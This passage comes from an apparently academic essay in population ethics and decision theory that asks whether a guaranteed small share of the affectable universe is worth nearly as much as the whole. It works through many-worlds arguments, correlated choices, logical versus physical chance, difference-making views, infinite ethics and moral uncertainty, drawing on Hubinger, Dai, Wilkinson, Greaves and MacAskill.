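To test that reply, let *f* be the fraction of all value-bearing resources that correlated choices control, and suppose that the rest will be put to good use whatever we do. If every correlated civilisation accepts a share *s*, the total is 1 − *f* + *fs*. The total is 1 if they all get everything within their reach and 1 − *f* if they all go extinct. We put these totals into the background-value formula, with 1 − *f* as the background. The table gives the value of a one per cent share as a fraction of the value of a full share.

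| Fraction *f* under correlated control | Logarithm | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05% | 1.03% |
| 0.5 | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| 0.9 | 3.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.99 | 15% | 4.6% |
| 0.999 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 0.9999 | 50% | 9.1% |

Even if our choice determined what happens to half of all resources, value would be close to proportional to resources on both curves. For one per cent to be worth half of the whole on the logarithmic curve, correlated choices would have to control all but one part in 10,000 of the resources, and for it to be worth 90 per cent, all but one part in 10²⁰. On these curves, Hubinger's reply needs only a modest claim about how weak the correlation is.

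Weak correlations reduce *f* further. Suppose civilisations like ours hold a tenth of all resources, and our choosing an option makes each of them five percentage points more likely to choose it. If there are many of them, our choice is then evidence about how about 0.5 per cent of all resources are used, so *f* is effectively about 0.005.

But *f* measures resources by how much they contribute to what we value, and civilisations like ours could be rare and still contribute most of that value. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, sketches a model in which agents' choices correlate much more strongly with those of agents who share their values than with those of other agents. He offers this as a reason to be sceptical about compromising with agents whose values differ. It could also strengthen the objection to Hubinger, because the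 civilisations whose choices mirror ours would also be the ones that produce what we care about.

Suppose one civilisation in a million shares our values and makes the same choices, while each of the others produces only a ten-millionth as much of what we value. Correlated choices then control ten elevenths of the value, but with logarithmic utility, a one per cent share is still worth only 4 per cent as much as the whole. It would be worth half as much if each of the other civilisations produced only about a ten-billionth as much. That might be true for someone who values only human culture, but it is much less plausible for someone who values happiness in any kind of mind.

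The reply doesn't work for the exponential curve, because the result there depends on the number of civilisations making the same choice, not on their fraction of the total. Suppose the curvature scale is one affectable universe, so that one per cent is worth 1.6 per cent of the whole if we choose alone. If 100 civilisations make the same choice, their shares add up to one affectable universe, and one per cent each is worth 63 per cent of the whole. With 230 civilisations, it is worth 90 per cent, however much good the rest of the multiverse contains. Correlation can therefore make a small share nearly enough even if the exponential curve is almost straight over the range one civilisation controls.

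### A quantum coin and a digit of pi

So far we have assumed that the lottery between extinction and the whole universe has the same result in every correlated world. This is how a *logical chance* works. If the prize depends on the trillionth digit of pi, we may not know the digit, but it is the same everywhere, so either every civilisation wins or none does. A *physical chance*, such as a quantum coin toss, turns out differently in different worlds.

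Dai imagined a powerful being who offers you the same two options in every branch where some version of you exists. With the first, he destroys the universe if the trillionth digits of pi and *e* are the same. With the second, he destroys it if a quantum random digit generator produces a zero. Each carries a risk of about one in ten, but Dai preferred the second because it can't destroy every branch.

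Someone objected by comparing the branches to two koalas in separate rooms, and asked why it would be better for one koala, picked at random, to die for certain than for both to die with a probability of one half. Another participant suspected that the preference depends on imagining a door between the rooms. Survivors could then repopulate the empty room, which would make losing one population less serious than risking both, but survivors can't move between branches.

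A reply in the same discussion shows that anyone whose values have diminishing returns should prefer the physical risk even without a door. Suppose there are *M* branches, each of which contains *N* happy people if all goes well and none otherwise. With a physical risk of one half, half of the branches survive, so the value is U(MN/2). With a logical risk of one half, the expected value is ½U(0) + ½U(MN). If *U* is the square root, the physical risk is worth about 0.71√(MN) and the logical risk 0.50√(MN). The two values are equal for all *M* and *N* only if *U* is linear.

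Dai asked how much extra risk we should accept to make a risk physical rather than logical. If value grows with the square root of the share of branches that go well, a 75 per cent physical risk is only as bad as a 50 per cent logical one, because a quarter of the branches provide half of the value. Similarly, a 19 per cent physical risk is as bad as a 10 per cent logical one.

The same reasoning applies to small shares. Suppose 10,000 worlds choose together, nothing else of value exists, and value is the square root of the number of affectable universes put to good use. Either each world accepts 1 per cent of its affectable universe, or each takes a 5 per cent chance of getting all of it.

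- If they accept the small share, they use the equivalent of 100 universes, for a value of 10.
- If they take independent physical chances, about 500 of them win, for a value of about 22.
- If they take a single logical chance, there is a 5 per cent chance that all 10,000 win, for an average value of 5.

The small share is better than the logical lottery but worse than the physical one. The logical lottery needs a 10 per cent chance of winning to match it, as it would for one civilisation alone. Any chance noticeably above one per cent is enough for a physical lottery, because the total is almost certain to be close to the average. So correlated choices can be used to defend small shares only if the gamble depends on a logical chance.

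The exponential curve is again an exception if the number of worlds is finite. Its value falls short of the ceiling by e^(−r/K), so adding the resources of separate worlds multiplies their shortfalls together. If the worlds' results are independent, the average shortfall for *M* worlds is one world's average shortfall raised to the power *M*. The better option for one world is therefore also better for any finite number. A civilisation whose curve makes one per cent worth 90 per cent of the whole should refuse a physical lottery at odds below 90 per cent, even if a trillion others are choosing with it. The lottery almost always gives a larger total, but the value of either total is usually so close to the ceiling that the rare disasters outweigh the difference.

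That exception disappears if we add up quantum branches by their weights. A quantum lottery with a 5 per cent chance of success then gives the whole universe to branches with exactly 5 per cent of the weight, so the weighted total is certain. If the curve applies to that total, even someone with an exponential curve should prefer the lottery to a sure 1 per cent.

It isn't always obvious which kind of chance is involved. One participant in the discussion of Dai's example thought asteroid strikes would be highly correlated between branches, since the asteroids' orbits were settled long ago. Someone replied that the branches containing a version of you fall into groups with different starting conditions. An asteroid might hit Earth in every branch of one group, but that group would be only a small fraction of all the branches. So an event can be almost certain in nearby branches and still count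 as a physical chance across the multiverse.

### Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?

Wilkinson extends the reasoning about physical chance into a general argument that evidential decision theory makes risk aversion pointless in moral choices. One of his examples is a choice between saving one person from drowning for certain and spinning a roulette wheel with a 1 in 37 chance of saving 38 people. The wheel saves slightly more than one person on average, but many people would still prefer the certain rescue.

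There are two main ways to accommodate that preference. One is a concave value function, such as the square root, which makes the certain rescue worth 1 and the wheel about 0.17. The other is Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility theory*, which drops the independence condition that value functions rely on. It starts with the worst possible outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. If the function squares the probability, the wheel is worth 38/37², or about 0.03.

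If each option is repeated 1,000 times, the certain rescues save 1,000 people, and the wheels save about 1,027 on average, usually within about 200 of that. The average square root of the number saved is about 31.6 for the certain rescues and 31.9 for the wheels, so the wheels are now slightly better. Wilkinson says 1,000 repetitions are enough to reverse the verdict on the squared-probability rule too, but a direct calculation shows it takes about 17,000. That doesn't damage his argument, which requires only that some number be enough.

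According to evidential decision theory, we face repeated options like these whenever we make a moral choice, because our choice is evidence about what many similar agents do, and their effects on others matter as much as ours. But a fixed, finite number of agents doesn't make every risk-averse theory agree with the average. For any given number, some value functions are concave enough to disagree, and exponential functions can disagree however many agents there are. The risk-weighted theory can also disagree if its weighting function has a jump near certainty.

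Wilkinson therefore relies on an infinite universe. Several leading theories in cosmology imply that infinitely many agents like us face nearly identical choices. The total value is then infinite whatever they choose, so he compares outcomes using a principle called *Expansionism*. One outcome is better than another if, for every point in space and time, it has more value inside every sufficiently large sphere centred on that point.

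Each civilisation might have to choose between a guaranteed 1 per cent of its affectable universe and an independent 2 per cent chance of all of it. If a large sphere contains *n* civilisations that all choose the same way, the guaranteed shares add up to the equivalent of 0.01*n* affectable universes, and the lotteries to about 0.02*n*. As the sphere grows, the lotteries' total will, with probability 1, eventually exceed the shares' total and stay above it. The lotteries therefore have the better outcome, so no attitude to risk can justify choosing the small share. If the chance were exactly 1 per cent, the lotteries' total would keep rising above the shares' total and falling below it, and neither outcome would be better.

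The argument makes several assumptions that people dispute:

- *The choice itself has to be evidence.* Evidentialists sometimes reply to similar cases that we learn everything relevant from our own desires before we choose. Wilkinson answers that similar agents also respond to their desires in similar ways, so we learn more from what we finally do.
- *Agents who choose the opposite have to be in the minority.* If 30 per cent of the civilisations reliably do the opposite of what we do, choosing the lottery gives an average share of 1.7 per cent, compared with 1.3 per cent if we choose the small share. Over half of them would have to do the opposite to reverse the verdict. Wilkinson thinks the agents we know give us reason to expect otherwise.
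- *Value has to add up across places.* This excludes views on which lives elsewhere make similar lives here less valuable, such as the Saturation View. Wilkinson suspects that any plausible view would give a similar result, because average and egalitarian views behave much like additive ones in large populations, but he doesn't prove it.

We also don't know that the universe contains infinitely many such agents. Wilkinson argues that a modest probability is enough, perhaps even 0.01 or 0.001, because the lottery is infinitely better if there are infinitely many agents, while the small share can be better by only a finite amount if there are finitely many. He concedes that someone with a bounded value function can reject this reasoning, but thinks such a function would have bizarre consequences in other cases.

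That concession is important to the debate about small shares. Many people accept a ceiling on value to stop long shots from settling every choice, so a one in 1,000 chance that the universe is infinite will do little to persuade them. The argument is harder for them to reject if they are nearly certain that the universe is infinite.

### When everyone's luck is the same

Wilkinson also considers that other agents' gambles may tend to succeed when ours does. If a strategy saves lives here, it may work elsewhere too. He replies that averages still converge when results are dependent, provided the gambles don't vary too widely and the dependence shrinks to zero as the distance between results grows. He thinks it does shrink this way, because the further away other agents are, the less we can learn about them from the outcome of our choice.

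A commenter on the paper argued that the dependence wouldn't fade with distance. An infinite universe contains infinitely many agents almost identical to us in almost identical situations. Distance also doesn't change what consciousness requires, or how hard it is to make an advanced AI pursue its designers' goals. Averaging over infinitely many results doesn't remove our uncertainty about a fact they all depend on.

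The commenter is right about gambles that depend on logical chances. Most real gambles probably involve both kinds of chance, and how the risk is split between them can change whether a gamble is worth taking. Suppose a civilisation gets the whole affectable universe only if its method of settling space is workable in principle, which is true in every world or in none, and it also has good luck locally. The overall chance of success is 2 per cent in both of the following cases. Value is the square root of total resources, where 1 means full use of every world.

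| Chance that the method works anywhere | Chance of local luck if it works | Value of the lottery | Value of a sure 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.5% | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The lottery is better in the first case and the small share is better in the second. In an infinite universe, we could still apply Wilkinson's argument separately to the possibility that the method works and the possibility that it doesn't. In the second case, the lottery would certainly do better than the small share if the method works and certainly do worse if it doesn't. We don't know whether it works, so our attitude to risk matters again.

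Logical facts matter even if no choices are correlated. Someone replied to Hubinger that many worlds make value proportional only for gambles that turn out differently in different branches, whereas logical facts can change how much value exists in total. One such fact is how easily chemistry gives rise to life.

Suppose that value is logarithmic, that our choice affects only our own civilisation, and that life is equally likely to be common or rare. Other worlds contain 100 times as much good as we could create if life is common, and a hundredth as much if it is rare. Using the whole affectable universe then adds 4.6 to the value if life is rare, but only 0.01 if it is common. So a bet that gives us the whole affectable universe if life is rare, and nothing otherwise, is worth over 460 times as much as one that pays out only if life is common. A guaranteed one per cent is worth about 70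 times as much as the second bet, even though that bet gives us fifty times as many galaxies on average. On the linear view, both bets are worth fifty times as much as the guaranteed share.

The same could be true of the dangers to our survival. If some technology destroys almost every civilisation that develops it, our prospects are poor and few other civilisations survive to make up for our loss. With diminishing returns, securing even a small share in that case could be worth more than gaining many galaxies in a universe where survival is easy and others have already filled most of the space.

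## Can one care only about the difference made in our own universe?

Other worlds weaken the case that a small share is nearly as good as everything only if a single curve covers all that exists. If the curve covers less, it can keep its shape however large the multiverse is. There are two main ways to limit what it covers. A *per-universe view* gives each universe its own curve and adds up the results, so the value of everything is v(g₁) + v(g₂) + …, where *v* is the curve and each *g* is the amount of good in one universe. A *difference-making view* applies the curve to the change we make, so the value of an outcome is v(total good − the good there would have been without us).

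On the earlier curve v(s) = 1 − 10^(−100s), a one per cent share is worth 90 per cent of the whole. This is true however many other worlds there are, on both a per-universe view and a difference-making view. On a per-universe view, the other worlds add the same amount to every option, and on a difference-making view they cancel out.

If aliens already fill a tenth of our universe, a per-universe view implies that our galaxies add only a ten-billionth of the value they would add to an empty universe. A difference-making view implies that our galaxies add the same value whether or not the aliens exist.

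### A curve for each universe

Hubinger acknowledged that someone could escape his many-worlds argument by caring about happy people per universe, but he thought this was as strange as caring about happy people per acre.

Taken literally, the number of happy people per universe is an average, and applying the curve to an average would barely produce diminishing returns. If there are a million universes, filling ours raises the average by only a millionth of what one universe can hold, and the curve is nearly straight over so short a range. The view therefore has to apply the curve to each universe separately before adding the results. Where people live then matters, even if it makes no difference to them. Two universes that are each one per cent full are worth 1.8 on the curve above, while one full universe and one empty one are worth 1.0, even though the second pair contains fifty times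 as many people, all just as happy.

It also matters where one universe ends and the next begins. If returns diminish separately in each galaxy, a civilisation that fills one per cent of the galaxies gets exactly one per cent of the value. If the boundary is far beyond our horizon, there may be enough good inside it to make a logarithmic curve practically straight over the range we can affect. So this approach favours small shares only if the boundary is fairly close to the edge of what we can affect. That edge is just the limit of how far a ship from Earth could get. A civilisation a billion light years away has its own affectable universe, about 95 per cent of which is also in ours, so these regions can't serve as separate units.

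### Other branches as chances

The branches of the quantum wavefunction are a more natural boundary, and Dai's suggestion that someone might value diversity within one branch relies on it. There is no definite number of branches, because branching is a continuous process, as Roko notes in *MWI, copies and probability*. But one can still apply the curve within each branch and average the results by the branches' weights.

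Someone who believes in only one world does the same calculation with probabilities. So a person who values branches in this way chooses as she would if there were a single world and quantum events were ordinary chances. The size of the wavefunction gives her no reason to value galaxies in proportion to their number.

Many people may already think like this. Roko imagines throwing a grenade at a man who says he places no value on copies of himself. The grenade has a quantum detonator, so it kills him in half of the branches, and in the other half he gets $100. If copies don't matter to him, the survivor should be grateful for the money. Roko concludes that we have a strong reason to care about our copies, though quite a few readers said they would accept the grenade. One commenter replied that we would feel the same about a detonator that relied on ordinary chance and created no copies. Another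 argued that people would still care about much the same things if physicists discovered that the other branches don't exist. If so, our attitude to the grenade is an attitude to risk and depends little on whether there are many worlds.

This view would also explain why Dai is less troubled by losing one of two identical Earths than by a quantum coin toss that might destroy the only one. Suppose that the first Earth in a branch is worth 1 and an identical second Earth adds 0.1. Losing the second Earth reduces value by 0.1, while the coin toss destroys the only Earth in half of the branches, a loss of 0.5. On the linear view, the second Earth is also worth 1, so losing it is twice as bad as the coin toss. *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* notes that our indifference to losing nearby copies doesn't fully extend to branches, and that we seem to have no theory of why. Treating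 branches as chances would explain the difference.

This view has a drawback, which Dai spelled out in response to Roko. Many of us value copies of ourselves in other branches, don't value copies that are elsewhere in space but not too far away, and think we ought to value both kinds in the same way. These attitudes conflict, so we have to give up at least one. Treating branches as chances means giving up the last, and Dai thought that this makes our values look rather arbitrary, since there seems to be no morally relevant difference between the two kinds of copy. He added that this might not be a big problem if human values are complex anyway. Hubinger is less tolerant of the arbitrariness and sees no reason to treat distance in space differently from being in another branch.

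Dai's example is also about *identical* Earths. If the second Earth held eight billion different people, few of us would regard its destruction as a minor loss. His intuition is therefore better evidence that copies add little value than that additional happy people add little value. And even a perfect justification for counting only our own branch would answer only the quantum version of the many-worlds argument. If space is vast, each branch contains countless distant civilisations, and anyone who wants to exclude them still needs a boundary in space.

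### Preferring what is worse at every level

Difference-making views don't need such a line. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare humanity's domain to a bubble rising from the ocean floor. On these views, only what we do inside our bubble matters, however many bubbles there are. Moorhouse and MacAskill's main objection is that such views can imply that we should prefer a gamble that is stochastically dominated in terms of total goodness.

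Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, show how this happens with a coin toss. If the agent does nothing, the goodness of the world will be 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Option A adds 10 either way, for a total of 20 or 10. Option B adds nothing on heads and slightly more than 20 on tails, for a total of 10 or slightly more than 20. B is clearly the better gamble for the world. But someone who is averse to risk in the difference *she* makes can prefer A, because with B she has an even chance of achieving nothing. If she values the square root of her difference, she prefers A until B adds 40 on tails. (A footnote in the working paper puts the switch at 22.5, but that doesn't follow from its own table.)

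The same thing can happen with galaxies. Suppose that life is equally likely to be common or rare. We can have one per cent of the affectable universe for certain, or gamble on getting all of it. The gamble succeeds if life is rare, but if life is common, rivals defeat us and we go extinct. The table shows the total good in existence, in units of what the whole affectable universe could hold.

| | Life is common | Life is rare |
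|---|---|---|
| Good in other worlds | 100.5 | 100 |
| Total if we take the sure 1% | 100.51 | 100.01 |
| Total if we gamble | 100.5 | 101 |

The worst total is 100.5 with the gamble and 100.01 with the sure share. The best is 101 with the gamble and 100.51 with the sure share. The gamble is at least as likely as the sure share to reach any given total. Yet on a difference-making view with the curve above, the sure share is worth 0.9 and the gamble only 0.5.

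The same conflict arises without this example's perhaps contrived link between our luck and what exists elsewhere, if we are uncertain enough about the rest of the cosmos. If that uncertainty is smooth and spread over fifty affectable universes' worth of good, a 2 per cent chance of the whole stochastically dominates a sure 1 per cent. On the difference-making view, we would still need a 90 per cent chance to prefer the gamble, so the view violates dominance in the choice it was meant to guide.

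This objection does not apply to a per-universe view, which gives every complete outcome a value and ranks gambles by the average value of their outcomes. Someone who follows the view never chooses an option that is dominated when outcomes are judged by the view's own standard of goodness, which is not the total amount of happiness.

### Whose difference, and compared with what?

People who care about making a difference can also undermine their shared aim. In another example from Greaves and colleagues, two people can each either save two lives for sure while causing a small harm, or take a fifty-fifty chance of saving four lives or none. The gambles are linked so that if both people take the risk, exactly one succeeds. Each prefers the safe option if the harm is small enough. Together they then save four lives and cause two harms, whereas if both had taken the risk, they would have saved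 four lives and caused no harm.

The waste is much greater with galaxies. Suppose two distant civilisations each choose between a sure 1 per cent of their own affectable universe and an even chance of all of it, and again exactly one of them would win the gamble. If both use the curve above, both choose the sure share, and together they fill the equivalent of 2 per cent of one universe. If both had gambled, one of them would certainly have filled its whole universe. They could avoid this waste by applying the curve to the difference they make together. But Greaves and colleagues point out that it is then hard to justify including only those two agents rather than everyone, which leads back towards caring about the total.

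The problem also arises within a civilisation. A curve that flattens early makes survival far more important than expansion for humanity as a whole, but if each of us applies it to her own achievements, we may neglect even our survival. Greaves and colleagues describe a donor whose $1,000 has perhaps a one in a trillion trillion chance of preventing human extinction. She may well prefer a health charity that will probably do a modest amount of good, even if she is convinced that trying to prevent extinction does more good on average.

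"The difference we make" also requires a baseline, and *Better difference-making views* objects that using inaction as the baseline gives one option a special status that a consequentialist can't justify. The choice of baseline matters a lot for small shares. If the baseline is extinction, a sure one per cent is worth 0.9, and we should refuse any lottery for the whole with less than a 90 per cent chance of success. If the baseline is instead the one per cent we would get by doing nothing special, the sure share makes no difference and is worth 0. Winning the lottery then adds 99 per cent of the universe, which is worth practically 1. Losing it takes away one per cent, which is worth −0.9 if losses mirror gains. The lottery is then worth taking if the chance of success is above about 47 per cent.

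One way to avoid this is to continue the exponential curve below zero, so that it gets steeper as losses grow. The required chance is then 90 per cent from either baseline. But *Better difference-making views* favours curves that treat gains and losses alike, partly because almost anything we do might backfire, so a steep aversion to losses supports doing nothing.

The essay also suggests a repair for the dominance problem. We match an option's worst outcome with the baseline's worst, its next worst with the baseline's next worst, and so on, rather than comparing the two state by state. In the example with rivals, extinction leaves a total of 100 or 100.5. The sure share raises each of these by 0.01. The gamble's outcomes, in order, are 100.5 and 101, so it raises each by 0.5 and is the better option. Under this version we never choose a dominated option, but our choices again depend on distant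 worlds. With the smooth uncertainty described earlier, we must prefer the 2 per cent chance of everything to the sure one per cent, so the view no longer favours a small, sure share.

### Partiality and responsibility

A defender can reply that dominance is the wrong test, because it compares one option's outcome in one state with the other option's outcome in a different state. If life is common, the sure share leaves the world better off than the gamble would have. Difference-making views do respect *statewise* dominance, the weaker principle that we should prefer an option if it turns out at least as well in every state and better in some. *Better difference-making views* allows that someone who thinks differences are made state by state might not care about any stronger principle.

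Greaves and colleagues argue that caring about one's own difference isn't benevolence, since a benevolent person wants the world to be better, whoever improves it. They don't claim that such a concern is always wrong. They suspect that people who avoid long shots in charity are often motivated by wanting their own lives to be meaningful. They think this motive is hard to sustain for someone who believes her life has meaning because she is benevolent.

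The idea that agents are responsible for what they do, and not for the state of everything, doesn't have to be self-centred. It is part of why many people think it wrong to kill one person to prevent two other killings. But it supports limiting our concern to our part of the universe better than it supports diminishing returns within that part. If we are responsible for what happens there, we seem to be as responsible for the last billion galaxies we leave empty as for the first.

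Partiality towards one's own civilisation is more promising. Someone with this partiality needs no baseline, because how well her civilisation fares is a feature of the outcome, whoever brings it about. Greaves and colleagues allow that even benevolence may give extra weight to one's nearest and dearest. It is less clear why this concern should level off as the civilisation grows. Parents who already have two children don't usually care less about a third. But a patriot typically wants her country to be secure, just and creative, and doesn't think it would be ten times better with ten times as many citizens. Someone who feels that way about human civilisation could think that one per cent of the universe is plenty for it.

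Many worlds can even strengthen her position, because a large background shrinks the impartial stakes but not the partial ones. Suppose her partial concern would have a thousandth of the weight of her impartial concern for all good lives if nothing existed elsewhere. On the curve x/(x + K), a vast background can make the impartial stakes 10¹⁵ times smaller, and her partial concern would then have about a trillion times the weight of the impartial one. She can accept everything Hubinger says about impartial value and still prefer the sure small share.

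The weak point is the assumption that people in galaxies ten billion light years away, perhaps millions of generations from now, would be *our* people in a sense that justifies partiality. If they wouldn't be, she has little reason to favour them over aliens.

### When the total is infinite

All of this assumes that the amount of good in existence is finite. If it is infinite, adding one galaxy or 20 billion leaves the total unchanged, so we can't rank our options by comparing totals. Hubinger set this problem aside, though he thought his argument would hold under whatever theory of infinite ethics one prefers. Someone replied that many such theories look a bit like caring about happy people per universe, which is partly right but depends on the theory.

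One approach gives less weight to good things the further away they are, so that the weighted total is finite. Suppose the weight falls by 63 per cent with each billion light years from Earth. The nearest one per cent of the affectable universe is then worth 69 per cent of the whole, even if we just add up the weighted good. Value is concave for a civilisation that spreads outwards, because each new galaxy is further from home and so counts for less. If the weight instead falls by 63 per cent with every hundred billion light years, the nearest one per cent is worth 1.1 per cent of the whole, which is nearly linear. Nothing seems to favour either rate, and both imply that people far from Earth matter less than equally happy people nearby.

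Another approach compares two outcomes only by what differs between them. If our choice affects only a finite region, we can add up the good in that region, and value is linear in our share. To get diminishing returns, one could apply a curve to the difference, but that is a difference-making view and has all the problems of one. Or one could apply the curve to everything inside a large sphere around us and let the sphere grow. With a logarithm, the value of a one per cent share then approaches one per cent of the value of the whole, because the background inside the sphere grows without limit. With an exponential curve, the relative value of that share stays the same as if we were alone.

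The example raised in Hubinger's thread was *UDASSA*, short for "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption". This proposal weights each person by the length of the shortest computer program that picks her out from everything that exists, with each extra bit halving her weight. The commenter argued that a person who is alone in a big universe is easier to pick out than one who lives among many others. A program can find the lone person by specifying the universe and describing what a human looks like, but to find a person among many, it must also specify which human.

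That would make value extremely concave. Picking one person out of 1,024 takes ten more bits, so each of them has 1/1,024 of the weight of a lone person, and together they count for no more than she would. But a program can also pick someone out by her exact location. The length of that program doesn't depend on how many other people there are, so the total weight from such programs grows in proportion to the population. If a full universe would get equal weight from description and from location, then one per cent of it would be worth 50.5 per cent of the whole, leaving aside the people who have already lived.

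Hubinger agreed that UDASSA might introduce a small effect of this kind, but guessed that it wouldn't substantially change his conclusion, because separation in space seems about as difficult to specify as separation across branches. The commenter replied "Maybe?" and said they didn't really know how to reason about it.

The disagreement depends on whether a short program can single out our universe before locating people within it. If it can, only our universe's inhabitants share the weight that comes from description, and a small population gets nearly all of it. If it can't, people everywhere else share that weight too. Our descendants' part of it then grows almost in proportion to their number, just as their effect on an average does when the background population is large. Hubinger's guess requires that singling out our universe takes more than a few bits, and nobody in the exchange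 tried to count them.

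## How should someone who is unsure choose between a sure small share and a chance of the whole?

A total utilitarian should swap a sure 1 per cent of the affectable universe for any chance of the whole above 1 per cent. Someone who is certain that a share s has value 1 − 10^(−100s) should refuse any chance below 90 per cent. Many people will find both views somewhat plausible without being certain of either. Someone who thinks the two are equally likely to be right might average the figures, value the small share at 45.5 per cent of the whole, and refuse any chance lower than that.

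The average assumes that the step from extinction to the whole universe matters equally on both views, but neither view implies this. If the step matters a hundred times as much on the total utilitarian view as on the other, the small share is worth only 1.9 per cent of the whole to her.

### Three views and two options

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the problem with three utilitarian views, and imagine someone who divides her *credence*, or confidence, equally among them. On the first, value has no limit in either direction. On the second, it has a ceiling and a floor. The third has the same ceiling but no floor, and it subtracts bads from goods before applying its curve. She has two options:

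- The *safety-focused* option has a 5 per cent chance of eutopia (a near-best future), a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia and a 5 per cent chance of extinction.
- The *upside-focused* option has a 70 per cent chance of eutopia, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia.

The first four rows of the table are their illustrative values. The last two follow from those four if eutopia is as good as the best feasible future and dystopia is as bad as the worst.

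| | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |
| Safety-focused option | 0.0501 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Upside-focused option | 0.6 | 0.6 | −999.3 |

Two of the three views favour the safer option, but a majority vote would ignore how much is at stake on each view. The upside-focused option is twelve times as good as the safer option on the first view, somewhat worse on the second, and far worse than extinction on the third.

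Averaging the three columns gives a guaranteed common-sense utopia a value of (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or 0.533. Moorhouse and MacAskill say this is exactly as good as a 54 per cent chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise. The correct figure is 53.3 per cent, so the 54 per cent lottery is slightly better. The error is harmless because the choice of scale matters far more.

### Putting the views on one scale

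Multiplying all of a view's numbers by a thousand doesn't change how it ranks gambles, but it makes the view count a thousand times as much in an average. So before averaging, we have to decide which difference in value to treat as the same size on every view. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider several methods. The simplest set the difference in value between two outcomes, such as extinction and the best feasible future, to be the same on every view. *Variance normalisation* instead gives every view the same spread of values over some fixed probability distribution of outcomes.

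They also try comparing the views in pairs. The unbounded view and the view with only a ceiling both let suffering add up without limit, so it seems natural to say that these views agree about how bad the worst future is. They support this by lowering the ceiling step by step. In the limit, the view becomes strict negative utilitarianism, which counts only suffering and plausibly agrees with ordinary utilitarianism about how bad it is. The two views with ceilings agree about everything better than extinction.

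In the table's numbers, the worst future is then worth −10,000 on the first and third views. The first view is symmetrical, so its best future is worth +10,000, but it is still worth 1 on the other two views.

The next table applies each method to the two options. Scores are comparable only within a row. The last column gives the value of a guaranteed common-sense utopia as a fraction of the best future's value. This fraction is also the lowest chance of the best future worth taking in exchange for the guaranteed utopia.

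| What the views are assumed to share | Safety | Upside | Common-sense utopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from extinction to the best future | 0.53 | −333 | 53% |
| Distance from the worst future to the best | 0.14 | 0.17 | 40% |
| Distance from the worst future to extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 | 40% |
| Spread of values | 0.66 | 0.64 | 34% |
| Whatever each pair of views agrees on | 167 | 1,667 | 0.03% |

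The fourth row requires probabilities, which here are 10 per cent for the best future, 50 per cent for common-sense utopia, 39.5 per cent for extinction and 0.5 per cent for the worst future. Using their own assumptions, Moorhouse and MacAskill also find the two options nearly equal by this method, with safety slightly ahead. Their results also match the first row, where safety wins easily, and the last, where the upside-focused option wins easily.

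The result in this example depends mostly on the chance of dystopia, though. If the 10 per cent chance of dystopia were a chance of extinction instead, the upside-focused option would win on all five methods. Even on the first method, which favours safety most, the safer option wins only if the chance of dystopia is at least about one in 20,000. The last column is therefore a better guide to what a small share is worth. There the first four methods roughly agree, and on all of them someone who spreads her credence evenly should refuse to give up common-sense utopia for a one-in-four chance of the best future. On the pairwise method, she should accept even a one-in-3,000 chance.

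### Which view should count for more?

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the three methods that fix two outcomes, because the best and worst feasible futures depend on how much space we can reach. When astronomers discovered how big the universe is, anyone using such a method would have had to cut the weight of the unbounded view to less than a billionth, even in decisions about a handful of people. That does seem absurd, since the size of the universe isn't evidence against total utilitarianism.

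They find variance normalisation more plausible, partly because it doesn't make the stakes higher in general for one view than for another. But its result depends heavily on the probability distribution. If the worst future has a probability of 2 per cent rather than 0.5, with extinction correspondingly less likely, the upside-focused option wins by 0.79 to 0.61. If it has a probability of 0.1 per cent, safety wins by 0.67 to 0.09. When dystopia is rarer, the spread of values is smaller on the view that considers it worst, so each unit of value on that view counts for more after rescaling. It is odd for someone to fear a 10 per cent risk of dystopia more because dystopias are rare in general.

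The pairwise method has a different weakness. Two views can agree on every choice between bads and still disagree about how much bads matter, because their agreement fixes only how bad each is relative to the others. A total utilitarian and a negative utilitarian might both say that a second galaxy of misery is as bad as the first, but this wouldn't show that a galaxy of misery is equally bad on both views. The method also needs the judgement that a moment of agony matters equally whichever view is right. A defender might say it would be strange to think otherwise, but that is an intuition about the case and doesn't follow from the views.

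Moorhouse and MacAskill say that, on both of the methods they find most plausible for comparing value across the views, the distance from zero to the best future is greater on the unbounded view than on either bounded one. So when every option is better than extinction, the unbounded view should have more influence than its credence alone would give it. They add that such comparisons are very difficult and that they don't want to press any strong conclusion.

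How much more influence the unbounded view gets varies greatly with the method used to compare the views. On the distribution used for the fourth row, the step from extinction to the best future is only 1.4 times as large on the unbounded view as on the view with a ceiling and a floor. On the pairwise method, it is 10,000 times as large. Someone torn between the straight line and the curve 1 − 10^(−100s) can make a similar comparison by assuming that both views agree about the value of the first few good lives. The whole universe is then worth 230 times as much on the straight line as on the curve. If she gives the two views equal credence, one per cent of the universe is worth 1.4 per cent as much as the whole. She would have to be more than 99.6 per cent confident in the curve to value that one per cent at half as much as the whole.

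This brings back the problem that led many people to diminishing returns. Suppose someone thinks that a common-sense utopia around one star is 80 per cent as good as anything could be, and gives the linear view a credence of one in a quadrillion. If the two views roughly agree about how good that utopia is, then on the linear view the whole universe is about 2×10²¹ times as good. She should then trade a guaranteed utopia for a one in 2.5 million chance of everything. If she rejected the linear view because it recommends such gambles, she is unlikely to accept them because of a view she thinks is almost certainly false. She can reasonably want a method for handling moral uncertainty that avoids fanaticism too, though any such method will have drawbacks like those of a ceiling on value.

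### Dividing the galaxies instead

A civilisation that already controls the whole affectable universe can divide it between different views. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a case in which most people have common-sense values and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the total utilitarians could have all the other galaxies. Each group would get a future very close to the best possible by its own standards.

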